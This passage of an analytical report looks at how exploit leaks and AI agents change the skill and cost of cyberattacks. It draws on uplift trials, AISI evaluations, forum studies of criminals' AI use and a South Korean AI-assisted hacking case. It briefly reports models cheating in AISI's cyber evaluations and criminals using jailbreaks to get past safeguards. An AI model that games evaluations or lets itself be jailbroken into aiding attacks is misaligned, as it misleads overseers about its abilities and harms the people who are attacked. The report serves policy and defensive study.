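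WannaCry could spread only to computers without Microsoft's fix, but NotPetya, one of the most expensive attacks on record, could also spread to computers that had it. NotPetya entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It could then use EternalBlue against computers without the fix and passwords stolen from memory against the rest. The password-stealing code came from Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy had published to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. One out-of-date computer could therefore expose a company that had updated nearly all the others.

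The worst damage came from North Korea and Russia, not from script kiddies. Both countries already had skilled hackers, and the leak saved them the work of finding a comparable flaw and writing a reliable exploit. Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The security company ESET recorded more attempts to use it in 2019 than in 2017. The leak also let defenders study the exploit and test their computers against it, but the fix that protected them had come out a month earlier.

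### Attacks before and after exploit code is published

Researchers have also compared attacks before and after exploit code for individual flaws became public. USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000) counted the websites vandals defaced each day from 14 days before to 28 days after each of eight releases. Defacements usually rose soon after the release. In some cases the large increase came months later, which the article attributes to early versions of the code being hard to use. That is plausible, but if the delay can be any length, the explanation could fit almost any increase.

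The same article has better evidence about what the attackers were doing. After two exploits for Linux and similar systems came out in the summer of 2000, defacements of Linux websites rose while defacements of Windows websites fell. Groups that had mostly attacked Windows switched to Linux. Part of the increase on Linux therefore came from people who were already defacing websites.

Keeping an exploit secret does not prevent attacks either. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras studied 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before the flaws were made public. After publication, attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, according to the summary in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). Harm did not necessarily rise as much, because a few secret attacks on well-chosen victims can be worse than thousands of failed attempts. Software makers also learn what to fix when a flaw is published.

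In 2021, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* examined almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of them, 3.7% showed signs of attack, and 1.3% had both. Attacks were recorded against about 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code (1.3 ÷ 6.5) and about 2.6% of those without it (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Vulnerabilities with public code were about eight times as likely to have a recorded attack, but most of them had none.

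Among the vulnerabilities that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without. Attacks also came 98 days earlier on average when the code appeared before the fix. Companies took longer to install a fix in those cases, 63 days on average compared with 53 when the fix came first. Because this was not an experiment, it can't show that publishing the code caused the extra attacks. People are more likely to write exploit code for flaws that are widespread and easy to attack, and attackers would favour those flaws even if nobody published the code. Kenna Security also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first.

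A few attackers can sustain a rise in attempts for years. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a software component used by a vast number of programs. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) found that scanning for it began the same day and spiked about a week later. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, recorded 704,407 attempts to exploit it at a group of unused internet addresses in India up to October 2025. More than half came from six addresses in Poland in 2023. Old exploits also remain useful because many systems stay unfixed. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) reports that attackers can keep using an exploit for two or three years before replacing it on a large scale.

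Defenders can learn from public exploits, but often do so slowly. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a way to automatically turn exploit code into rules for detecting attacks in a computer's logs. Of the 45 vulnerabilities used to test the method, 37 already had a published rule. For 33 of those, the first rule appeared a median of 22 days after the exploit became public. During that time, attackers could run the exploit while defenders still had to work out what to look for.

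### Which attacks increased?

| Tool | What rose after the release | How long it lasted | Dependence on unfixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Nothing visible in the yearly reports | No measured rise | High: it looked for known weaknesses |
| Metasploit | Attacks using each new exploit | One or two days in the 2007 study | High for most exploits |
| Cobalt Strike | Use by ransomware gangs | Years | Low: intruders use it once they are inside |
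| Mirai | Infected devices and the number of groups using them | Infections peaked after two months, but variants remain | High: it needed factory-set passwords or unfixed flaws |
| EternalBlue | Two worldwide outbreaks, then repeated attempts | Days for the outbreaks, years for the attempts | Total for WannaCry, partial for NotPetya |

Easier tools brought more attacks, but mostly by helping people who were already attacking. Ransomware gangs used Cobalt Strike, governments used EternalBlue, and the people who tried new Metasploit exploits within a day were probably not beginners. The best evidence of newcomers comes from Mirai and Mafiaboy, and both involved denial-of-service attacks. An attacker who only wants to take a website offline has nothing left to do once the tool has worked. A ransomware attacker still has to negotiate with the victim and launder the money, which none of these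 tools did.

Tools that relied on known flaws did less damage where people had installed the fixes. Most of the weaknesses that SATAN looked for had a fix, for example. Updates gave less protection against Cobalt Strike, because an intruder with a stolen password does not need a flaw to get in.

### Laws against attack tools

The Budapest Convention requires its members to outlaw making or supplying tools for computer crime, but exempts tools for authorised testing. Since one program can serve both purposes, lawmakers have tried to distinguish them by intent.

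Since 2008, section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to make or supply a program intending it to be used for a computer offence, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. Security researchers complained that anyone who publishes a tool such as Metasploit knows that some criminals will download it. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely available and has a substantial legitimate use. This makes a case against an honest researcher unlikely, but an exemption in the Act would give more certainty.

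Germany's section 202c, in force since 2007, punishes people who prepare a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Researchers feared that this covered ordinary testing tools. Some took exploits off their websites, and the German developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it. The technology site TecChannel tested the law by reporting the government's information security agency for linking to a password-cracking tool, but prosecutors declined to pursue the case. In 2009 the Constitutional Court dismissed several complaints against section 202c, reasoning that it covers programs written for crime, not every program that criminals could use.

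There is no sign that either law stopped any of these tools from spreading. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike came from the United States, and anyone in Britain or Germany could still download Metasploit. The people who released Mirai and EternalBlue had already risked punishment for more serious crimes. The laws may have discouraged others from publishing a tool, but there would be no record of that.

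Section 3A has been more useful against people who openly sell attacks. The operator of the booter Titaniumstresser admitted an offence under it. He had carried out 594 attacks himself, so prosecutors did not have to settle the legal status of a dual-use tool.

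## How does AI change the skill and money an attack needs?

Earlier tools such as Metasploit and Mirai each automated part of an attack and left the rest to the user. An AI agent can attempt the whole attack and try something else when a step fails. It could end the shortage of attackers by letting people without the skill carry out attacks. It could also let skilled attackers target many more victims for the same money.

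### Ability without training

For most of history, anyone who could do something difficult had learned the skill. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Bruce Schneier argues that computers let people do things they lack the skill to do, and that AI is quickly widening this gap between ability and skill. He calls modern AI systems a "universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. Skilled attackers still get more out of these systems, but the systems need less and less guidance. Schneier's warning about script kiddies, who never had the long training that also teaches ethics, applies equally to people who get the ability from an AI system.

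Amodei reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he thinks few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a stable personality, and so has a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. AI could give an expert's ability to a "disturbed loner" who lacks the expert's reasons for restraint.

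As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, one in 100,000 wants to cause mass harm and one in 10,000 is able to. If motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, so about nine in ten such countries would have nobody with both. If AI raises the share who are able to one in ten, the expected number rises to 100. Amodei thinks that able people are less likely than others to have the motive. If he is right, the starting number is even lower and the increase is larger.

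Both arguments fit medicine and biology better than hacking. Many hackers learned from other criminals on forums, where nobody taught them professional ethics, and some had few well-paid legal jobs open to them. A skilled LockBit affiliate attacked a children's hospital and carried on working. Skill was therefore a weaker guarantee of good behaviour among hackers than among virologists, though the shortage of skilled people still limited the number of attackers.

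Amodei says the best objection to his view, though he seldom hears it, is that people who could use AI to kill may not do so. A biological attack might infect the attacker, and it could take months of patient work that most disturbed people would not finish. He replies that some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are patient, and that such an attack only has to happen once. The objection is weaker for computer crime, because many people already want to steal or extort money and an attack may take an AI agent hours instead of months. But Amodei is less worried about cyberattacks than biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

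### Attacks that adapt to each victim

AI could also change which attacks are profitable for skilled criminals. Herley's account of targeted and scalable attacks explains that, before AI, they could put a lot of effort into a few rich targets or very little into each of a million people. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, let criminals attack many people with the level of effort once reserved for a few. Their argument concerns a competent gang that is short of time and money, so it does not depend on beginners becoming hackers.

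One way to value an attack is to multiply the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit. This explains why criminals ignored software with few users, since finding a flaw in it costs far more per user. It also explains why ransomware does the same thing to every victim. Something else on a victim's computer may be worth more to the criminal than the locked files, but finding it would take hours of reading.

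Carlini and colleagues tested whether models available in early 2025 could do this work. In several experiments, they used half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

| Task | Result | Cost of running the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in the Enron emails | More than 600, against about 300 for conventional software | $60–100, against $1.50 |
| Find material for blackmail in the same emails | One employee's affair with a colleague | Several thousand dollars |
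| Find flaws in 200 browser extensions with under 1,000 users each | 19 real flaws, three of them serious | $270 |
| Find private financial documents among a million public images | 12 | About $10,000 |
| Send $500 from a customer's open session on a bank's website | The model worked through all 18 steps | $3 |

Most of these attacks would have lost money at the time. The images cost more than $800 per useful document. The serious flaws in browser extensions cost $90 each to find, excluding the time researchers spent checking 54 reports by hand, 35 of which were wrong. The bank transfer cost $3, but the real bank would have stopped it by asking the customer to confirm a payment to a new recipient.

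Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to change this. By early 2025, a small model found the Enron passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Mistakes also matter less to criminals than to most users. If one attempted theft in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income.

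Speaking a less common language may also protect people less than before. The researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of them containing passwords, into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, conventional software found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many as in English. The number the AI model found varied by no more than 6% between languages.

Phishing is the clearest case of a targeted attack becoming cheap. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* describes a study in which 54% of recipients clicked a link in personalised emails written with AI, compared with 12% for generic emails. Human experts did equally well, but using AI cost up to 90% less. The targeted attack in the earlier example cost $50 per person and needed $1,000 from each success to break even. If the cost fell by 90%, to $5, it would need only $100. Far more people have $100 to steal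 than $1,000, though getting someone to click a link is only the first step in stealing it.

Companies with weak security may lose the most if AI makes an attack cost almost nothing, because being small and obscure would no longer protect them. Murphy and Stone argue that labour had limited the number of attacks, since there were always more vulnerable companies than attackers had time for. A government survey they cite found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many firms without such a policy escaped because no criminal had bothered with them, and their managers saw each year without an attack as a reason not to spend more on security.

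### The attacker's calculation with cheap labour

In the hypothetical attack from the start of this report, the expected gain was $5,000, the labour cost $4,000, and the attacker regarded punishment as equivalent to losing $200,000. The chance of punishment that would stop the attack is

(gain − cost) ÷ penalty

If an attack using human labour makes a profit of $1,000, a $200,000 penalty would deter it only if the police caught at least 0.5% of attackers ($1,000 ÷ $200,000). If AI cuts the cost of labour to $100, the profit rises to $4,900, and the police would have to catch about 2.5% ($4,900 ÷ $200,000), or five times as many, to have the same effect.

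*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that an AI agent called ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. A version of ARTEMIS that cost $59 an hour found about as many vulnerabilities as the cheaper one, so spending more on AI does not always produce a better attack.

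Prices were lower by July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. That much of a penetration tester's time would cost about $1,200. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro respectively. None of the three models completed the simulation, so these are the costs of incomplete attempts.

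The table applies the measured prices to the hypothetical attack, which would take a penetration tester about 67 hours. It assumes that AI succeeds as often as a person.

| Who does the work | Cost | Profit if the chance of punishment is 0.3% | Chance of punishment that would stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at $60 an hour | $4,000 | $400 | 0.5% |
| ARTEMIS at $18.21 an hour | $1,200 | $3,200 | 1.9% |
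| Claude Opus 4.6 at $85 per 20 hours of human work | $280 | $4,120 | 2.4% |
| AI at the invented price | $100 | $4,300 | 2.5% |

Most of the change comes from the first big cut in cost. Even if labour were free, a 2.5% chance of punishment would be enough to deter this attack, because the gain is only $5,000. Cheaper models make little further difference to how often the police must catch attackers to deter it, but they continue to increase the number of victims worth attacking. The 2.5% threshold is about eight times the share of reported incidents that lead to an arrest, which Third Way estimates at 0.3%.

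AI saves less for attackers with poor job prospects. For someone who could earn only $10 an hour legally, ARTEMIS would have cost more than doing the work themselves. But at $85 for 20 hours' work, or $4.25 an hour, AI is cheaper even for that person.

Other costs do not fall as fast. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a possible flaw found by a model is worth much less than an exploit that works reliably, and that the price of such an exploit will not fall to the cost of running the model. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which is cheap for a gang that can use it on thousands of people but too much for an attack expected to make $500. Criminals also still have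 to launder the money they make.

The gain from an attack could also fall if cheap tools attract more attackers to the same victims. If the expected gain dropped from $5,000 to $1,000, a 0.45% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the attack even if labour cost only $100. Competition would then have restored most of the law's effect, but only after many more people had started attacking those victims.

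### What AI can do in tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides the most useful public evidence on whether AI can replace a skilled hacker. In the simpler of its two kinds of test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at them.

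The harder test was the 20-hour simulation, which has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Even if a run of the newer Mythos version cost five times the $85 for an Opus run, each success would cost about $700, well below the $1,200 for human labour.

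AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. They succeeded so often at the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could no longer measure their limit.

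Real companies are harder to attack than these simulations. The models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A criminal who sets off an alarm may lose access or leave evidence for the police. AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do.

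Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests by different organisations. It estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The lead was mainly in writing exploits and was less clear in finding flaws. The companies that tried it reported many more serious flaws than usual, but they had up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

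Finding and confirming flaws no longer requires the most advanced models. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on real software and concluded that AI agents could find flaws and confirm them without human help by October 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, matched this ability within months. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months during most of 2025.

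Lbath and colleagues also examined more than 300,000 public records of vulnerabilities. The number disclosed more than doubled in 2026, but the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first attack on it had not noticeably changed. If a shortage of people who can write exploits had mainly held attackers back, attacks should have started sooner after disclosure. It may be too early to see the effect, and the records don't include attacks that nobody detects.

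### Novices with and without AI

Finding out what an unskilled person can do with AI requires measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Tests of a model alone don't measure this. The best experiment on uplift in hacking is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out. Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

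AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers suspect that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, which could matter for real crime because many beginners give up early.

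The models' safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused had to ask at least three more times. A criminal using an open-weight model without safeguards would not have this problem.

The trial was soon out of date because its participants used AI as a chatbot, asking for advice and doing the work themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, including the harder ones that people in the original trial had failed after up to eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave the agent no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

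This is strong evidence that the skill barrier fell sharply between the chatbots of August 2025 and the agents of April 2026. But it is not a second trial, because researchers rather than novices ran the agent and there was no comparison group. The targets also had no active defenses. One model built on another's progress against the same target, so at least some of the work may have been easier than it looked.

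However, a large competition suggests that AI helps experts more than beginners. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. But the result fits what early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 told Axios, that these models work best when skilled people direct them (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). AI could therefore let beginners attempt ordinary attacks and still leave experts far ahead.

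The amount of help also depends on the crime. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft, using rubrics that law-enforcement experts helped write. Text models gave minimal practical help compared with an ordinary web search, although open-weight models stripped of their safeguards gave substantially more. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The tasks were done on a computer, so someone who can answer the questions may still fail in a laboratory. Hacking has no such gap, because the real crime also takes place on a computer.

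### Do criminals need better exploits?

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks much of the alarm about Mythos rests on a mistaken idea of why people attack. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, he argues that attackers want a result, such as money, and take the easiest way to get it. He says most can already get it with phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, so an AI that finds new flaws does not help them much. Allodi and colleagues found that criminals with one working exploit gain little from a second, which supports his argument.

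Saxe adds that similar predictions failed in the past. Artificial voices, fake videos and chatbots that write convincing messages are now cheap and easy to use. Each has helped some criminals, but he sees no sign of the flood of scams and misinformation that many people expected.

One reader disagreed in a comment on the essay, noting that losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Much of that increase came before convincing chatbots existed. Reported losses had already reached $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Losses grew about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but these totals cannot show whether it did.

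Saxe's argument is convincing about new exploits but less so about labour. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that ordinary hacking does not need a model as advanced as Mythos. This supports Saxe's view that exploits are not the bottleneck, but it also means that a cheap open-weight model may be enough to carry out the simple attacks criminals already favour, and in greater numbers. Saxe expects criminals to adopt AI gradually, and suggests asking which attackers it would let do things they could not do before.

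### Which attackers were short of skill?

| Group | Main limit before AI | Likely effect of cheap AI |
|---|---|---|
| Booter customers | Almost none for denial-of-service attacks, but they could not break into systems | Makes break-ins possible |
| Ransomware affiliates who earned nothing | Breaking in for some, getting paid for others | Helps with breaking in |
| Fraudsters | Time, languages and moving the money | More victims per fraudster |
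| Established gangs | Time, laundering and victims who refuse to pay | Makes smaller victims worthwhile |
| Terrorists and lone extremists | Skill for some, lack of interest for others | Enables those who were willing but unable |
| Governments | Fear of retaliation | Faster work for the same hackers |

LockBit's records give a rough idea of how many affiliates were held back by a lack of hacking skill and how many by other problems. Some of the 75 who never negotiated with a victim probably didn't know how to break in, and an AI agent might have helped them. Better hacking skills would have been less useful to the 39 who negotiated but were apparently never paid, because they had already attacked a victim.

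Successful criminals are often less skilled than their reputation suggests. *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, in Communications of the ACM, cites Lapsus$ and Killnet as groups that succeeded with simple methods, such as tricking employees and flooding websites with traffic. Such people could still commit crimes, but their lack of skill limited which ones.

Governments already had skilled hackers, and Carlini and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to add little to what those hackers could do. Skill mattered most for people who wanted to cause physical damage and had no state behind them. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM in October 2025 that attacks on industrial equipment require detailed knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may not have. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's second simulation, an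 attack on a network that controls industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker would still have to get into a real plant's network first, and nobody was monitoring the simulated one.

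## What have criminals done with AI so far?

A test can prove that an AI system can break into a network, but criminals may ignore the system, or try it and make no money. In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry separate three kinds of evidence about harmful uses of AI. Evidence of plausibility shows that a system can do the harmful thing at least once, evidence of performance shows how well and how reliably it does so, and evidence of observed use shows that someone has used AI this way in the real world.

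Carlini and colleagues showed that such an attack is plausible when they got a model to send $500 from a customer's open banking session. AISI's repeated attacks on simulated networks measure how well models perform. Observed use is the best guide to what criminals are doing, but it leaves out crimes that nobody noticed or connected to AI. It also doesn't show that AI made a difference, since a fraudster who translates an email with a chatbot could have used an ordinary translation website.

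### A prediction from 2023

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, and within about a week someone had leaked it publicly. Many people feared that large amounts of machine-written disinformation would follow. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton predicted little misuse. They argued that getting people to read and believe false stories had always been harder than writing them, and that a language model did little to help with the harder task.

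Nearly two years of evidence was consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Criminals used AI mainly to write messages, fake voices and alter videos, and there were few reports of anything more ambitious. But they were writing about systems that produce text. An AI agent that breaks into a company does some of the difficult work itself, so Narayanan and Kapoor's success in 2023 is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

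### What criminals tell each other

The most systematic evidence about ordinary cybercriminals comes from the messages they write to one another. Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched their collection of more than 100 million forum and chat messages for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI system write a program from a plain-language description). They kept 97,895 discussions that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

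Software sorted these discussions by topic. Two researchers read 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others. They chose some discussions at random, some by topic, and some with an AI model that searched for talk of vibe coding. The model's selection was misleading on its own because it consisted mostly of long debates about AI coding, which were rare on the forums. The random samples showed more of how members actually used AI.

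Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI up to the end of 2025, but little change in hacking. They saw no credible account of a member using a language model to find a new vulnerability. When one member explained how to hide malicious code with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that security analysts would be glad if the next generation of malware were made this way.

Beginners were especially interested in "dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safeguards, of which WormGPT was the best known. Members often asked for free access to these products but hardly ever described using them successfully. The apparent makers of one product withdrew it in 2024 and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

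Members then became interested in jailbreaks, ways of getting a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. From late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards made AI less useful to beginners, even though a determined person could get around them. One sign of this effect is that members could charge for what mainstream models refused to do. In 2023, for example, a member was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each.

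AI was more useful to people who could already program. They used it for routine code, much of it for legal jobs and hobbies, and they could spot its mistakes. Beginners who wanted to attack someone usually did better with a ready-made script.

Criminals used AI most in businesses that already relied on volume. They filled websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money and ran large numbers of fake social media accounts. One romance scammer described winning victims' trust with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, a live video call with a fake face. Others complained that AI hurt their business because lonely men could now talk to a chatbot instead.

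### Wider use in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 discussions. The extra seven months added about 77,000, or 11,000 a month, up from about 2,600 a month. Some of the additions may be older discussions that the researchers had only just collected, so this is a rough measure of how quickly interest grew.

From January 2026, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legal software companies did. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Only people with existing skills used it effectively, and beginners complained that they could get nothing useful from it. Many members announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from the program.

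Members sometimes discussed using AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. They also sold each other fake access to Claude. Freelance programming work was becoming scarce, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that unemployment among programmers may affect cybercrime more than the AI tools do. Unemployment would reverse the effect of a good job market, which gives skilled people a reason to stay out of crime.

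The study uses forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups, large gangs or governments. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would have led to guides and services for sale on the forums, as booters did. That argument is weaker for AI than for earlier tools, because a person with an AI agent needs less help from other criminals. The data also end seven weeks before the most productive part of the best-documented case, which took place in South Korea.

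### Reported attacks more than doubled

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. By 17 November 2026 it contained 289 cases. In most, AI only assisted a person, for example by faking a voice. In 92, AI did some of the attack work on its own or with limited human direction.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work | Share |
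|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

There were 97 more attacks in 2026 than in all of 2025. The number in which AI did attack work rose by 66, which accounts for most of the increase. Nobody had reported an attack of this kind in 2024.

These are counts of published reports, so they depend on what people notice and choose to write about. AI companies and security firms have published more about misuse as public interest has grown, which could raise the count even if criminals' behavior stayed the same. The list also gives every case the same weight, so a 2023 hoax call in which a cloned voice may have persuaded a mother that kidnappers had her daughter counts as much as a campaign against a hundred companies.

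The growing share of attacks run by AI is better evidence than the growing total, because a general rise in publicity should affect both these attacks and those where AI only assists. But a story about an autonomous AI hacker is more likely to attract attention than one about a well-written phishing email, so the reported share may be too high.

The quality of the evidence varies too. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Miessler (2026), who made the list, acknowledges in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that it is bound to have missed some attacks and got others wrong.

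Miessler also tracks 154 free programs that direct AI agents to attack computers. Investigators have found 26 groups using 14 of them (9%) in real attacks, and have tied seven of the programs to confirmed breaches. Attackers seem to ignore most of these programs, as they ignored most software vulnerabilities before AI. The true share used in attacks could be higher, because some use may go undetected.

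### Losses reported to the FBI

The two kinds of fraud in the table account for more than half of the losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. In investment fraud, a scammer persuades the victim to put money into something worthless or fictitious. In business email fraud, the scammer poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send a payment.

| Year | All reported losses ($ billion) | Investment fraud | Business email fraud |
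|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 8.6 | 3.0 |

Investment fraud accounts for about half of the increase both from 2020 to 2022 and from 2022 to 2025, so the main cause of growth existed before criminals had convincing chatbots.

Business email fraud is a better test of AI's effect, because a fluent message or a cloned voice should especially help someone impersonating a manager. Losses from it rose only about 11% from 2022 to 2025, roughly in line with inflation. There is no sign of a surge, although AI may have helped some fraudsters while companies got better at checking payments.

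The FBI also counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI for 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of the total. Victims often can't tell that a voice or message is artificial, so the true share could be much higher. But some of these frauds would have worked without AI.

The FBI's loss totals contain very little information about hacking. Fraud accounted for 83% of losses in 2024. Reported ransomware losses that year were about $12 million, while Chainalysis traced $892 million in ransom payments worldwide. The FBI's ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and many companies report no amount. A large increase in break-ins could therefore barely change the FBI's total.

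### Sixty break-ins in 44 days

In October 2026 police in Seoul announced the arrest of a 32-year-old man whom they accuse of leading a data-theft ring. Over 13 months, the ring allegedly broke into about 90 South Korean organisations, including 21 golf courses, 12 private schools and three funeral companies, and stole 8.2 million records. The police called the arrest the country's first for large-scale hacking with generative AI, according to *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026).

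The man first searched for weaknesses with ordinary scanning tools. At the end of August he began using an AI coding agent with ARTEX, a free Chinese program that runs penetration tests with little human direction. He broke into 60 companies between 31 August and 13 October. These dates come from 何 (2026), *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*.

That leaves about 30 break-ins before he adopted these tools. This earlier period lasted about 350 days. The figure is approximate because the police have not given the exact date in September 2025 when the ring started.

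| Period | Break-ins | Days | Break-ins per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to 30 August 2026 | About 30 | About 350 | 2.6 |
| 31 August to 13 October 2026 | 60 | 44 | 41 |

The pace rose about 16-fold after the man adopted AI tools. This is some of the best public evidence of how much AI helps a criminal, because it compares the same person before and after. In the RAND trial, by contrast, AI chatbots made little measurable difference.

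The comparison still has several weaknesses. It covers one person, and the figures come from police before any trial. He may have spent more hours on hacking in September than in the spring. He also became less selective about targets once he had AI, so the later victims may have been easier to break into. For example, several golf courses might have used the same booking software, so one flaw would have let him into all of them.

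The police may also have counted the later break-ins more completely, because AI agents often keep detailed records of what they do. If investigators missed half of the earlier break-ins, the true number was 60 and the pace rose about eightfold. Only much larger errors could explain the whole increase.

### The suspect was not a beginner

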